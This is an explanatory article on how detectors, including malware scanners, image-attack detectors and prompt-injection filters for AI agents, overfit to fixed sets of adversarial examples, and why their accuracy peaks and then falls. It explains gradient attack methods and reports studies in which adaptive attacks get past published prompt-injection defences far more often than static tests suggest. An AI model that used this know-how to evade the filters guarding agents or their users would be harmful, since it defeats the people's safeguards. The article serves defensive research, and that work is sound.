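# Overfitting to a fixed set of adversarial examples in neural-network detectors: why accuracy peaks and then collapses

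## What is a fixed adversarial set, and what counts as a collapse?

In machine-learning security, a detector is a classifier, usually a neural network, that decides whether an input is harmful, fake or manipulated. Malware scanners, filters that look for hidden instructions in text, and networks that spot doctored images are all detectors. Attackers alter their inputs until a detector lets them through. Developers collect these altered inputs, label them correctly and train detectors on them. A fixed adversarial set is a collection that developers make once, usually against an earlier model, and reuse unchanged.

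When a detector trains on such a set, its score on the stored attacks can climb and stay high while its accuracy against unfamiliar attacks peaks and then falls, sometimes steeply. This is a form of overfitting, in which a model fits the particulars of its training examples and does worse on new ones.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most detectors output a score between 0 and 1, which operators read as the probability of an attack. The operator picks a threshold, and the system blocks whatever scores above it.

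An AI agent is a language model that can call tools such as an inbox or a calendar. Some of the text it reads through these tools is written by outsiders, who can plant instructions in it. A prompt-injection filter is a small classifier that screens each tool's output before it reaches the agent. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) gives the example of a filter called PIGuard, which assigns a score of 1.00 to a banking tool's harmless confirmation that it has updated a password. A system that drops flagged outputs then fails the user's task.

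A malware detector works the same way on files. In *Bytes to Threats*, Eljamal and Hendawi (2026) trained a network on the first 50,000 raw bytes of executable programs and tested it on 17,211 malicious and 13,022 benign files. It flagged 16,966 of the malicious files, so its true positive rate (TPR, also called recall), the share of attacks that a detector flags, was 98.6%. It also flagged 253 benign files, for a false positive rate (FPR) of 1.94%. Accuracy, which counts both kinds of error together, was 98.35%. Accuracy can hide a high FPR. Among the 5,011 test files with the most random-looking bytes, accuracy was 99.06% even though the FPR was 14.24%, because few of those files were benign.

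Raising the threshold lowers both the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR), so a TPR is hard to interpret without the corresponding FPR. In the tests of *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), one filter caught 90% of attacks but also flagged 69% of harmless texts. Researchers therefore often report the TPR at a fixed FPR, commonly 1%. Even 1% can be too high, as *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) shows for a filter that splits a document into $N$ windows and flags the whole document if any window scores too high. An FPR of $p$ per window becomes $1-(1-p)^N$ per document, which is 98% for $p = 0.01$ and $N = 402$.

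Two further measures apply under attack. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under a named attack of a named strength. Attack success rate is the share of attacks that get past the detector or achieve their goal, and that "or" causes confusion. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for prompt-injection filters, count an attack as successful once the filter passes it, whether or not the language model behind the filter then obeys. On that definition the attack success rate is simply one minus the true positive rate. Other authors count only attacks that do their damage. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, found that definitions varied so much between papers in their field that direct comparison was impossible. (Their "detectors" locate objects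 in photographs, which is a different sense of the word.)

### How attackers compute adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model misjudge it. The standard methods for making one come from image classification and start from the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which measures how wrong a model with weights $\theta$ is on input $x$ with correct label $y$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and adjusts $x$ to raise it.

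Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which does this in one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that increases the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign and moves every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in that direction. Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such small changes suffice. If the model has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the attack shifts its output by $\varepsilon m n$. That shift grows with the number of inputs, although no single input moves by more than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images of handwritten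 digits.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes, for instance all changes of at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel. The projection $\Pi$ moves the result back inside the limit whenever a step overshoots. PGD-10 takes ten steps, so it needs roughly ten times as much computation as FGSM, but it usually finds inputs on which the model does worse.

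A classifier's robust accuracy depends on the choice of attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports results for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Its robust accuracy was 46% against the strongest attacks, which used its own gradients, and 64% against transfer attacks, which an attacker computes without access to the target network.

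Malware is harder to alter than a photograph because the program still has to run, so attackers often append bytes that it never executes. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports such attacks on MalConv, a neural malware detector, using 1,000 malicious files that it normally catches. Random padding got none of the files past the detector, and padding copied from benign files got at most 1% through. When the padding was chosen by following the detector's gradient for 20 steps, one kilobyte got 2.6% of the files through and ten kilobytes got 16.8% through. Whether this detector can fairly be called robust to padding therefore depends on the attack.

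### Two training objectives

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Everything then depends on when the developer computes them.

With a fixed set, the developer takes some earlier model with weights $\theta_0$, finds a damaging change $\delta_i$ for each training input $x_i$, and stores the results. Training then minimises the average loss on the stored examples:

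$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta,\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i), \qquad \delta_i \approx \arg\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta_0,\, x_i + \delta,\, y_i)$$

With fresh attacks, the change depends on the model as it stands now. This is the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues, written here for a finite training set:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x_i + \delta,\, y_i)$$

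The attacker tries to solve the inner maximisation, and the trainer tries to solve the outer minimisation. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so in practice trainers approximate it with a few steps of PGD.

Every stored $\delta_i$ belongs to $\mathcal{S}$, so the loss on the stored examples can never exceed the worst-case loss on the same inputs. A low value of the second objective therefore guarantees a low value of the first. But a model can bring its loss on the stored examples to nearly zero while some other change in $\mathcal{S}$ still makes it fail.

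Both approaches are in use, and so are mixtures. Goodfellow and colleagues recomputed their FGSM examples throughout training, so the examples always targeted the current model. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) describes a mixture, in which new adversarial examples continuously replaced a random part of a stored pool. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), Metzen, Genewein and colleagues trained a detector of adversarial images both ways. They first used a precomputed dataset from a "static" adversary, which has access to the image classifier but not to the detector. Later they used attacks generated anew for each small batch of images by a "dynamic" adversary, which can also use the detector's gradient.

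Fixed sets remain attractive because attacks are slow to compute. Winter and colleagues trained their object detectors for 20 or 50 passes through a set of photographs attacked in advance. Three of the attacks took between 17 and 84 seconds per image, so repeating them on every pass would have made training much slower.

### Three meanings of "iteration"

An iteration curve plots performance against training time, but authors measure that time in at least three units.

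The smallest unit of training is the optimiser step, a single update of the weights from one batch of examples. An epoch is one full pass through the training set. Shire and Kim trained one of their filters on 27,093 prompts for three epochs in batches of 16, which comes to about 1,700 steps per epoch and 5,100 in all. Papers often use both units. Eljamal and Hendawi, for example, raised the learning rate over the first 1,000 "iterations" of a 30-epoch schedule.

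The largest unit is the round, one cycle of collecting attacks and retraining the detector on them. A round may contain many epochs, and the data change from one round to the next. Each point on a curve of accuracy by round represents a whole training run. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* compares an unchanged malware model with one retrained every month. On the data for September 2020, the unchanged model caught 96.2% of malware and the retrained model caught 99.5%.

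A drop "within three iterations" could therefore take a fraction of a second or three months. The steps inside an attack such as PGD-10 are also called iterations, but they change the input, not the detector's weights.

### Fixed for training, fixed for testing

A set of attacks can also stay fixed only for testing, which carries different risks. A frozen test set makes results comparable because a change in score between two epochs cannot come from a change in the test. Shire and Kim froze all the data in PIDS-Bench and published checksums so that anyone can verify that it hasn't changed.

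*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) is a malware benchmark that includes a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products all missed at first. None of these files appear in the training data. The benchmark's baseline detector, which uses decision trees rather than a neural network, caught 94.48% of malware at a 1% false positive rate on the ordinary test set. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which equals 1 when every malicious file ranks above every benign one, fell from 0.997 on the ordinary test set to 0.572 on the challenge set. This measure drops when malicious files are rare in the test, as they were here, but rarity cannot explain the whole drop. A separate test with even fewer malicious files, all from families absent from the training data, still gave 0.899.

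A frozen test is weak because its attacks do not adapt to the detector. Liu used only ready-made attacks from public benchmarks and describes the resulting detection rates as upper bounds, since an attacker who targets a specific filter would lower them. A detector can score well on a frozen test and still do very poorly against fresh attacks.

### What counts as a collapse

A collapse is the loss of much of a detector's peak accuracy on a named test within a few iterations. For example, a detector that falls from 90% to 55% in two epochs has collapsed. If the test has equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs, guessing already gives 50%, so the detector has lost nearly all its advantage over guessing. A drift from 90% to 86% over a hundred epochs is a decline, which may matter just as much in the end but probably has a different cause. There is no natural cut-off between a decline and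 a collapse.

A collapse has to be defined "on a named test" because an accuracy curve can't be interpreted without knowing which attacks went into it. Liu found that, at a 1% false positive rate, PIGuard catches 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of doctored emails, tables and code questions, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) set a threshold for each of three released filters on one dataset and applied it unchanged to others. The share of attacks that the filters missed ranged from 1% to 97%. Neither study changed any weights, yet the two PIGuard figures would look like a collapse if someone plotted them as consecutive points on one curve.

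Even on a single test, a change in detection rate is hard to interpret without the false positive rate. The monthly retrained malware model caught 99.1% of malware in January 2020 and 95.9% in February, but its false positive rate also fell, from 0.34% to 0.03%, so it may just have become less likely to raise an alarm on any input. Error on ordinary and adversarial inputs can also change differently within one training run. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that their network's error on ordinary validation images had levelled off while its error on adversarial ones was still changing, and they used the adversarial error to decide when to stop training.

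When a curve does peak and then fall, there are six candidate causes:

- The stored attacks have gone stale: they exploit the weaknesses of an earlier model, and the detector has learned to resist them without becoming any harder to attack afresh.
- The detector is gradually overfitting, so that robust accuracy keeps rising on the training data while it slips on test data (robust overfitting).
- It has suddenly overfitted to a weak attack, and still repels the one-step attack used in training but not stronger ones, a change that can happen within a single epoch (catastrophic overfitting).
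- It is forgetting, which means that training on new attacks has damaged its performance on older attacks or on ordinary inputs.
- The test has changed, through different attacks, different harmless inputs or a different threshold.
- The fall is down to chance, which is a real possibility when Shire and Kim could train the same filter five times, varying only the random seed, and get best thresholds anywhere from 0.01 to 0.904.

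## Why does fitting stored attacks not protect against new ones?

Stored attacks target an earlier model, so a detector with a low loss on them can still fail against new ones. Whether it does depends largely on how it reached that low loss.

A detector can lower its loss on stored attacks by relying more on whatever makes an input harmful, which an attacker can't remove without spoiling the attack. It can also do so by learning the marks that the attack method happened to leave on the stored inputs. These marks are often easy to learn because one method applied to one model tends to leave similar marks on thousands of examples, but learning them doesn't help against an attacker who leaves different ones.

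Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, traced one such signature to the blank border around images of handwritten digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel had proposed detecting adversarial versions of these images with principal component analysis, which represents each image as a mixture of fixed patterns, ordered from those that vary most between images to those that vary least. Adversarial images contained unusually large amounts of the last patterns because the attacks of the time altered border pixels that are almost always blank. The top two rows, for example, are entirely blank in 99.9% of the images. When Carlini and Wagner restricted their attack to the earlier patterns, the detector missed it. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no blank border, they found no detectable difference between adversarial and ordinary images even without this restriction.

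### A worked example

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A detector reads two features of each input, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and computes the score

$$s = x_1 + u\,x_2.$$

A positive score means "harmful". The harmful input is $(1, 0)$ and the benign one is $(-1, 0)$, so only $x_1$ indicates harm. These inputs score 1 and −1 for any $u$, so accuracy on ordinary inputs is always 100% and can't be used to infer $u$.

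Training starts at $u = 0.1$. An attacker may change each feature by up to 0.95 and wants the harmful input to score below zero. Lowering $x_1$ reduces the score, and so does lowering $x_2$, because $u$ is positive. Lowering both by 0.95 gives $(0.05, -0.95)$, which scores $0.05 - 0.095 = -0.045$ and gets through. The developer labels this point "harmful", stores it and trains on it.

For any later value of $u$, the stored attack scores

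$$s_{\text{stored}} = 0.05 - 0.95\,u.$$

A fresh attacker looks at the current $u$ first and moves $x_2$ in whichever direction lowers the score, so the fresh attack scores

$$s_{\text{fresh}} = 1 - 0.95\,(1 + |u|) = 0.05 - 0.95\,|u|.$$

The two formulas differ only in the absolute value, and they agree as long as $u$ is not negative.

| $u$ | Score of stored attack | Score of fresh attack | Attacks caught |
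|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.045 | −0.045 | neither |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | both |
| −0.5 | 0.525 | −0.425 | stored only |
| −1 | 1.0 | −0.9 | stored only |

Training on the stored attack only moves down this table. With the usual logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-s})$, the gradient with respect to $u$ is $0.95/(1 + e^{s_{\text{stored}}})$. This is positive for every $u$, so each step of gradient descent lowers $u$. The two original inputs contribute nothing to this gradient because their $x_2$ is zero.

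The drift helps at first. While $u$ is between about 0.053 and −0.053, the detector catches both the stored attack and the fresh one. Once $u$ falls below that range, the detector treats a negative $x_2$ as a sign of harm, a pattern that holds only for the stored attack. A fresh attacker now raises $x_2$ and submits $(0.05, 0.95)$. By $u = -1$, the stored attack scores as high as the unaltered harmful input, while the fresh attack scores −0.9, much further from detection than when training began. On an iteration curve, detection of fresh attacks would rise from 0% to 100% and fall back to 0%, while detection of the stored attack would reach 100% and stay there.

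Training on fresh attacks stops at $u = 0$. While $u$ is positive, the attack lowers $x_2$ and training pushes $u$ down. If a step makes $u$ negative, the next attack raises $x_2$ and training pushes $u$ back up. Fresh attacks prevent this failure but don't rule out catastrophic overfitting.

The drift also happens when both weights can change. Long training with the logistic loss then tends towards the line through the origin that separates the two original inputs and the stored attack by the widest margin, which is the line with $u = -1$. The example simplifies the shape of the curve because it has only one harmful input, so detection can only be 0% or 100%. A real test set contains many inputs that cross the boundary at different times. A developer could stop training inside the safe band, but would need fresh attacks to know when the detector was there.

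### A control experiment on income data

Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, ran nearly this comparison on a trained network. They were studying fairness and included the stored attacks as a negative control, a condition they expected to fail. Their models are classifiers, not detectors, and predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The data contain 45,222 records, and an attacker may alter six numerical fields, such as age and weekly working hours. They measure attack strength in standard deviations of each field.

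For the control, Rivas and Frank first trained a model on ordinary data, froze it and computed ten PGD copies of the training data against it. They then trained a new model on the ordinary data plus the stored copies. For comparison, they trained another model on PGD attacks regenerated against its current weights throughout training. Finally, they attacked each model with ten steps of PGD computed against that model. The table gives results for a network with one hidden layer of 64 units, measured by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes and would be 50% for guessing.

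| Training data | No attack | Strength 0.1 | Strength 0.2 | Strength 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 78.27% | 73.77% | 68.58% | 62.75% |
| Ordinary data and ten stored PGD copies | 78.61% | 34.12% | 13.17% | 4.45% |
| Regenerated PGD attacks | 77.53% | 76.61% | 75.55% | 74.20% |

The network trained on stored copies scored highest of the three without an attack, so someone choosing by an ordinary test would have picked it. At attack strength 0.3, it was wrong almost every time and did far worse than the network trained without attacks. Changing the threshold would not have fixed this, because the probability that the network ranked a random high earner above a random low earner fell from 0.91 without an attack to 0.02 at strength 0.3.

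A score so far below guessing fits the worked example at $u = -1$. A network that ignored the six fields would be immune to this attack, and one that used them moderately would lose some accuracy, as the network trained on ordinary data did. A network can be wrong 95% of the time only if it depends heavily on features that the attacker can reverse. Logistic regression, a linear model like the one in the example, showed a milder version of the same pattern. Its balanced accuracy at strength 0.3 was 29.58% after training on stored copies, 64.12% after ordinary training and 71.88% after training on regenerated attacks.

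Rivas and Frank's experiment was limited to one dataset and two small models, and their attack changes numbers without checking that the altered record could describe a real person. They reported only averages for the stored-copy models because they had not kept the values for each random seed. If the 4.45% is an average over three seeds, as it is for the other models, no single run can have scored above 13.4%. Besides the age of the attacks, the two kinds of adversarial training differed in their inputs, since one mixed ordinary inputs with ten altered copies of each and the other used only altered inputs. The figures also describe only finished models, so although they are consistent with a peak and a fall during training, they don't show one.

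### Detectors of adversarial images

Metzen and colleagues found the same problem in detectors in 2017. Their detector was a small network that took its input from the inner layers of an image classifier. They trained the static version on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and one stored adversarial copy of each, then tested it on new photographs altered by the same method. The detector's accuracy was above 80% for every attack strong enough to push the classifier's accuracy below 30%.

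The dynamic adversary, by contrast, moved the image at each step in the direction

$$(1-\sigma)\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x J_{\text{cls}}\big) + \sigma\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x J_{\text{det}}\big),$$

where $J_{\text{cls}}$ is the classifier's loss, $J_{\text{det}}$ is the detector's loss, and $\sigma$ sets how much effort goes into fooling each. With $\sigma$ at 0.3 or 0.4, the static detector's accuracy fell close to the 50% of guessing, and the classifier was still right less than 30% of the time. A second detector, trained on this adversary's attacks with a random $\sigma$, stayed above 70% whatever $\sigma$ the attacker chose. Metzen and colleagues had worried that a detector and an attacker that keep adapting to each other might oscillate, with the detector unlearning earlier lessons. In their experiments, training converged stably.

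Metzen and colleagues also measured how well a detector trained on one attack recognises another. On photographs from ten classes of ImageNet, a larger image collection, a detector trained on FGSM had 89% accuracy on FGSM but only 61% on one version of DeepFool, an attack that searches for the nearest point at which the classifier changes its answer. A detector trained on another version of DeepFool had between 81% and 91% accuracy on all five attacks in the test. On CIFAR-10, however, detectors trained on DeepFool transferred poorly, while those trained on an iterative attack similar to PGD transferred fairly well, so training on the strongest attack is not a reliable solution. They suggested that transfer depends on whether different attacks choose consistently among the many possible changes to an image.

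Carlini and Wagner responded later that year by testing ten detection methods, including this one. Two of the others, by Grosse and colleagues and by Gong and colleagues, train a detector on a fixed set of attacks against the undefended classifier. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt both for handwritten digits, using their own attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools a model. When they attacked the undefended classifier with new images, the two detectors caught 98.5% and 98% of the altered images. When they aimed the same attack at the defended system, it succeeded every time. The average change, measured as a straight-line distance between images, rose only from 2.05 to 2.26 for one detector and 2.31 for the other.

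The 98% figures came from images that neither detector had seen in training. The detectors even generalised from attacks that barely fooled the classifier to attacks that fooled it with high confidence. A conventional train-test split of the images therefore does not reveal the problem, because the test attacks still target the old model.

In a test by Carlini and Wagner, keeping the detector's weights secret gave little protection, at least when the attacker knew the training method and had similar data. They split the training images in half, gave one half to the defender and used the other to train a substitute detector. Attacks computed against the substitute fooled the real system 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than the same procedure needed without a defence.

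Carlini and Wagner also rebuilt Metzen and colleagues' detector. It caught 99% of simple attacks such as FGSM. After training on Carlini and Wagner's own attack, the best version caught 81% of new examples and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images. When the attack targeted the detector as well as the classifier, the detector failed completely, and the altered images still looked like the originals. However, Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the static version. They did not test this stronger attack on the detector that Metzen and colleagues had trained on regenerated attacks, so that detector's 70% may be optimistic.

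### When protection carries over to another attack

Stored attacks would be useful if ones that are quick to generate could replace slower ones. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested this for malware, network traffic and text in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. AIMED, an attack that rewrites a Windows program and checks that it still runs, takes about 45 seconds per example. PGD takes 0.002 seconds, but it only alters the numbers that a detector extracts from the program, and the altered numbers may not correspond to any working program.

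Their malware detector was a random forest (a collection of decision trees), not a neural network. Before any hardening, it correctly flagged 76.25% of the programs that AIMED had modified. The researchers then altered 1,500 malicious programs with one attack at a time and retrained the detector on the results. Besides AIMED and PGD, they used two versions of MoEvA2, an attack that searches by trial and error and can follow some of the file format's rules.

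| Attack used for retraining | Accuracy against AIMED |
|---|---|
| None | 76.25% |
| PGD | 76.83% |
| MoEvA2, obeying format rules | 75.75% |
| MoEvA2, ignoring them | 75.35% |
| AIMED | 95.24% |

Only retraining on AIMED itself helped. Raising the number of PGD or MoEvA2 examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference. Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the directions in which the attacks moved a program's features and found little overlap between AIMED and the others, with an average cosine similarity of 0.39 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). PGD changed almost all the features slightly, whereas AIMED mainly changed particular groups, such as those recording which system functions a program imports.

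The 95.24% also shows that a stored set can be useful. AIMED makes at most ten modifications to a file, from a limited repertoire, and the detector seems to have learned to recognize them. An attack with so few options can't change its signature as much as a gradient attack on a photograph can.

The results were the opposite for botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The detector was a neural network that examined traffic records, and the realistic attack was FENCE, which keeps quantities such as packet counts and byte counts consistent with one another. Training on PGD, which ignores such rules, raised accuracy against FENCE to 100% on all three datasets, including one where it had been 0%. The two attacks moved inputs in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities between 0.88 and 0.97. On the dataset that the researchers examined in detail, both attacks changed the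 number of bytes sent from one network port more than any other feature.

Similar direction and fresh attacks could each have contributed to the botnet result, so comparing it with the malware result doesn't isolate the effect of direction. The researchers regenerated the botnet detector's training attacks as the detector changed, while the malware detector trained on a fixed set. The malware detector's PGD examples also came from a separate neural network, because PGD needs gradients that a random forest doesn't have.

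Results for text fell in between. The attack that took little compute introduced misspellings, and the realistic ones replaced words with synonyms. On a dataset of offensive tweets, training on misspellings raised the classifier's accuracy against one synonym attack from 11.56% to 19.2%, while training on that attack itself raised it to 43.21%. Four times as much training on misspellings did not close the gap. Protection did carry over between attacks that worked alike, since training on the first synonym attack also raised accuracy against a second one from 18.45% to 44.95%.

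### Static and adaptive tests of prompt-injection defences

Tests of prompt-injection defences still often use a fixed list of attacks. Shire and Kim, for instance, assume the attacker gets no feedback from the filter, and they leave adaptive attackers out of scope. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that static benchmarks measured resistance to known attacks, which readers mistook for resistance to attackers. Some newer benchmarks include both kinds of test. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), which covers instructions hidden in web pages, has an adaptive version that first tries each injection as written. If the injection fails, a language model revises it based on the agent's response.

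The gap between the two kinds of test can be large. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Two of the defences, which mark or repeat parts of the prompt to keep the model on the user's task, had attack success rates as low as 1% on a static benchmark but more than 95% under the adapted attacks.

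These results don't all concern detectors, and only some of the 12 defences involved training on stored attacks. Nasr and colleagues also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, since they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two detectors, PIGuard and PromptGuard. It tests seven defences on AgentDojo and counts an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the injected task. For an agent built on the small language model Qwen3-4B, the strongest static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. The results for the two detectors were as follows.

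| Defence | Static attacks, average success | Adaptive attacks, average success | Strongest static attack | Strongest adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 5.7% | 50.0% |

Part of the gap comes from the choice of tasks. The static tests used 420 attacked tasks, but adaptive attacks take a lot of resources, so He and colleagues ran them on only 40, chosen because the undefended agent had already been vulnerable on them. That choice probably raised all the adaptive figures, but it is unlikely to explain a tenfold rise for PIGuard, because the average for the undefended agent hardly changed. On those 40 tasks, adaptive attackers did about as well against an agent with PIGuard as against one with no defence.

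A difference in threshold is the most likely reason that PIGuard has a low figure in static tests but, in Liu's finding, catches only 2.1% of AgentDojo's injections at a 1% false positive rate. At its normal setting, PIGuard blocks much more text, including harmless text that the agent needs. In He and colleagues' static tests, the agent completed 44.5% of its users' tasks without a defence and 33.8% with PIGuard.

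Another benchmark, *AutoDojo* (2026), reports the same pattern. PIGuard reduced the success of static attacks to 0.0% on every language model tested, yet adaptive attacks regained some success against most of the defences that had stopped the static ones. A low static success rate can also be weak evidence that a defence works. Against an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, the static attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence at all, so any filter placed in front of that agent would have looked excellent. Against some weak defences, adaptive attacks did slightly worse than the static attack, because the benchmark requires every adaptive injection to differ from the stored ones that already worked.

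He and colleagues explain the failure of filters much as in the worked example. A filter trained on a fixed set of injection templates learns features of their wording, and an attacker can change the wording while keeping the aim. Training on stored attacks did not always fail so badly. MetaSecAlign, a language model fine-tuned to ignore injected instructions, let through 3.5% of static attacks and 12.5% of adaptive ones on average, well below the undefended agent's 32.1%. But the adaptive attackers in that study were limited, in several cases to between 80 and 260 attempts per task. Nasr and colleagues, who set no such limit, tested 12 defences, including MetaSecAlign, and judged none of them robust.

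Developers of guard models retrain in rounds, adding newer attacks to the training set. This may achieve less than expected if the new attacks resemble one another. He and colleagues tried this with the Qwen model itself, not with a separate detector. They trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for every success, and added its output to a set of static attacks. The attacker had found two templates that worked and kept producing variations on them. After training on the enlarged set, the model was more vulnerable to one unseen family of attacks, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, but the average across all five unseen families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. An adaptive attack that evolved its injections by trial and error still succeeded 40.0% of the time, down from 57.5%.

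## Why can robustness peak and then decline over long training?

Recomputing attacks at every step keeps them matched to the current network, but the training inputs they modify are still a fixed sample. With a training set of 50,000 photographs, epoch 200 uses the same photographs as epoch 1, and a large network can memorise each one along with a small region around it. This can cause robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new inputs gradually falls.

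### The curves

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) gave the first full account in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, using image classifiers rather than detectors. In their main experiment, they trained a large Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs against PGD-10, which could change each pixel by at most 8/255. They divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by ten at epochs 100 and 150.

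Robust test error (100% minus robust accuracy) dropped abruptly to 43.2% after the first cut, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, even though robust error on the training images kept falling. Robust accuracy declined gradually rather than collapsing, losing about eight points over roughly a hundred epochs. Error on ordinary test images fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so a developer who watched only ordinary accuracy would have missed the decline.

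The same pattern appeared on three other image collections:

| Dataset | Attack limit | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The ImageNet figures are less reliable than the others. They come from further training of a network that another group had released, and the final error varied by about nine points between epochs. Error on ordinary images also rose, from 37.0% to 50.5%, so robust overfitting may not have been the only problem.

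Because the peak came right after a learning-rate cut, Rice and colleagues tried four smoother schedules on a smaller network. The curves became smoother, but the best result was always worse than with the abrupt cut, and robust overfitting still occurred. Robust overfitting doesn't seem to require a cut. On SVHN, they started with a learning rate of 0.01, which the CIFAR-10 runs reached only after their first cut, and robust error began rising before any cut. A low learning rate may let the network fit finer details of its training images.

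Faster optimisation doesn't remove the decline. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) compares Muon, a newer method for updating weights, with standard gradient descent. An image counts as correct only if the network withstands several types of attack on it. By epochs 10 to 15, Muon had reached 40–44% accuracy on this measure and gradient descent 25–35%, but several Muon runs still overfitted later.

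Excessive network size doesn't by itself explain the decline. When Rice and colleagues doubled the width of their Wide ResNet, it still overfitted, but its lowest robust error fell from 43.2% to 41.8% and its final robust error from 51.4% to 48.8%.

Researchers have proposed at least five causes, which lead to different expectations:

| Proposed cause | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
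| The network memorises hard or mislabelled examples | Easing the pressure to fit those examples reduces the decline |
| The loss landscape becomes sharp | Flattening it reduces the decline |
| The network drops features that several classes share | Use of shared features rises and falls with robust accuracy, and the effect needs at least three classes |
| The training attack becomes too weak | A stronger attack succeeds on the training examples themselves |
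| The attacker maximises the wrong quantity | Changing the attacker's goal removes the decline, but only with three or more classes |

### Memorisation

A network can be accurate on ordinary inputs and robust on its training set without being robust in general. Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, describe a classifier that does exactly this:

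$$f(x) = \begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } x \text{ lies within } \varepsilon \text{ of a training example } x_i,\\ f_{\text{clean}}(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $f_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary classifier, accurate but easy to attack. No attack of size $\varepsilon$ on a training example can leave the memorised region, so robust training accuracy is perfect. A new input falls outside those regions and is classified by $f_{\text{clean}}$ alone, so it is still easy to attack. Li and Li proved that memorising $N$ examples with $D$ input values each takes roughly $N \times D$ extra parameters. In the worst case, the number of parameters needed for robustness on new inputs grows exponentially with $D$. Memorisation therefore achieves a low training loss with fewer parameters.

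They also used a simplified two-class problem to show how training can get there. Each input has one patch that indicates its class and other patches of random noise. The network learns the class signal first. The attack cancels most of that signal, which leaves some loss on every example, and the network reduces this loss by fitting each example's noise. New inputs have different noise, so the fit doesn't help with them. In a simulation with 20 training examples, accuracy under attack reached 100% on the training set but only 17.5% on test data, while accuracy on unattacked test data was 98.5%. The attack was as large as the signal, so low test accuracy under attack was expected. The 100% training accuracy is more informative, because the network could not have reached it by using the signal.

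Real training sets have no labelled noise patches, so Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, looked for photographs that a network cannot learn robustly. They trained 60 copies of ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, using six methods and ten random seeds, and examined each copy at its peak. Under PGD-10, every copy misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The number fell to 1,559 for the largest network they tried. A larger network could often classify these images correctly, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain most of the 5,217.

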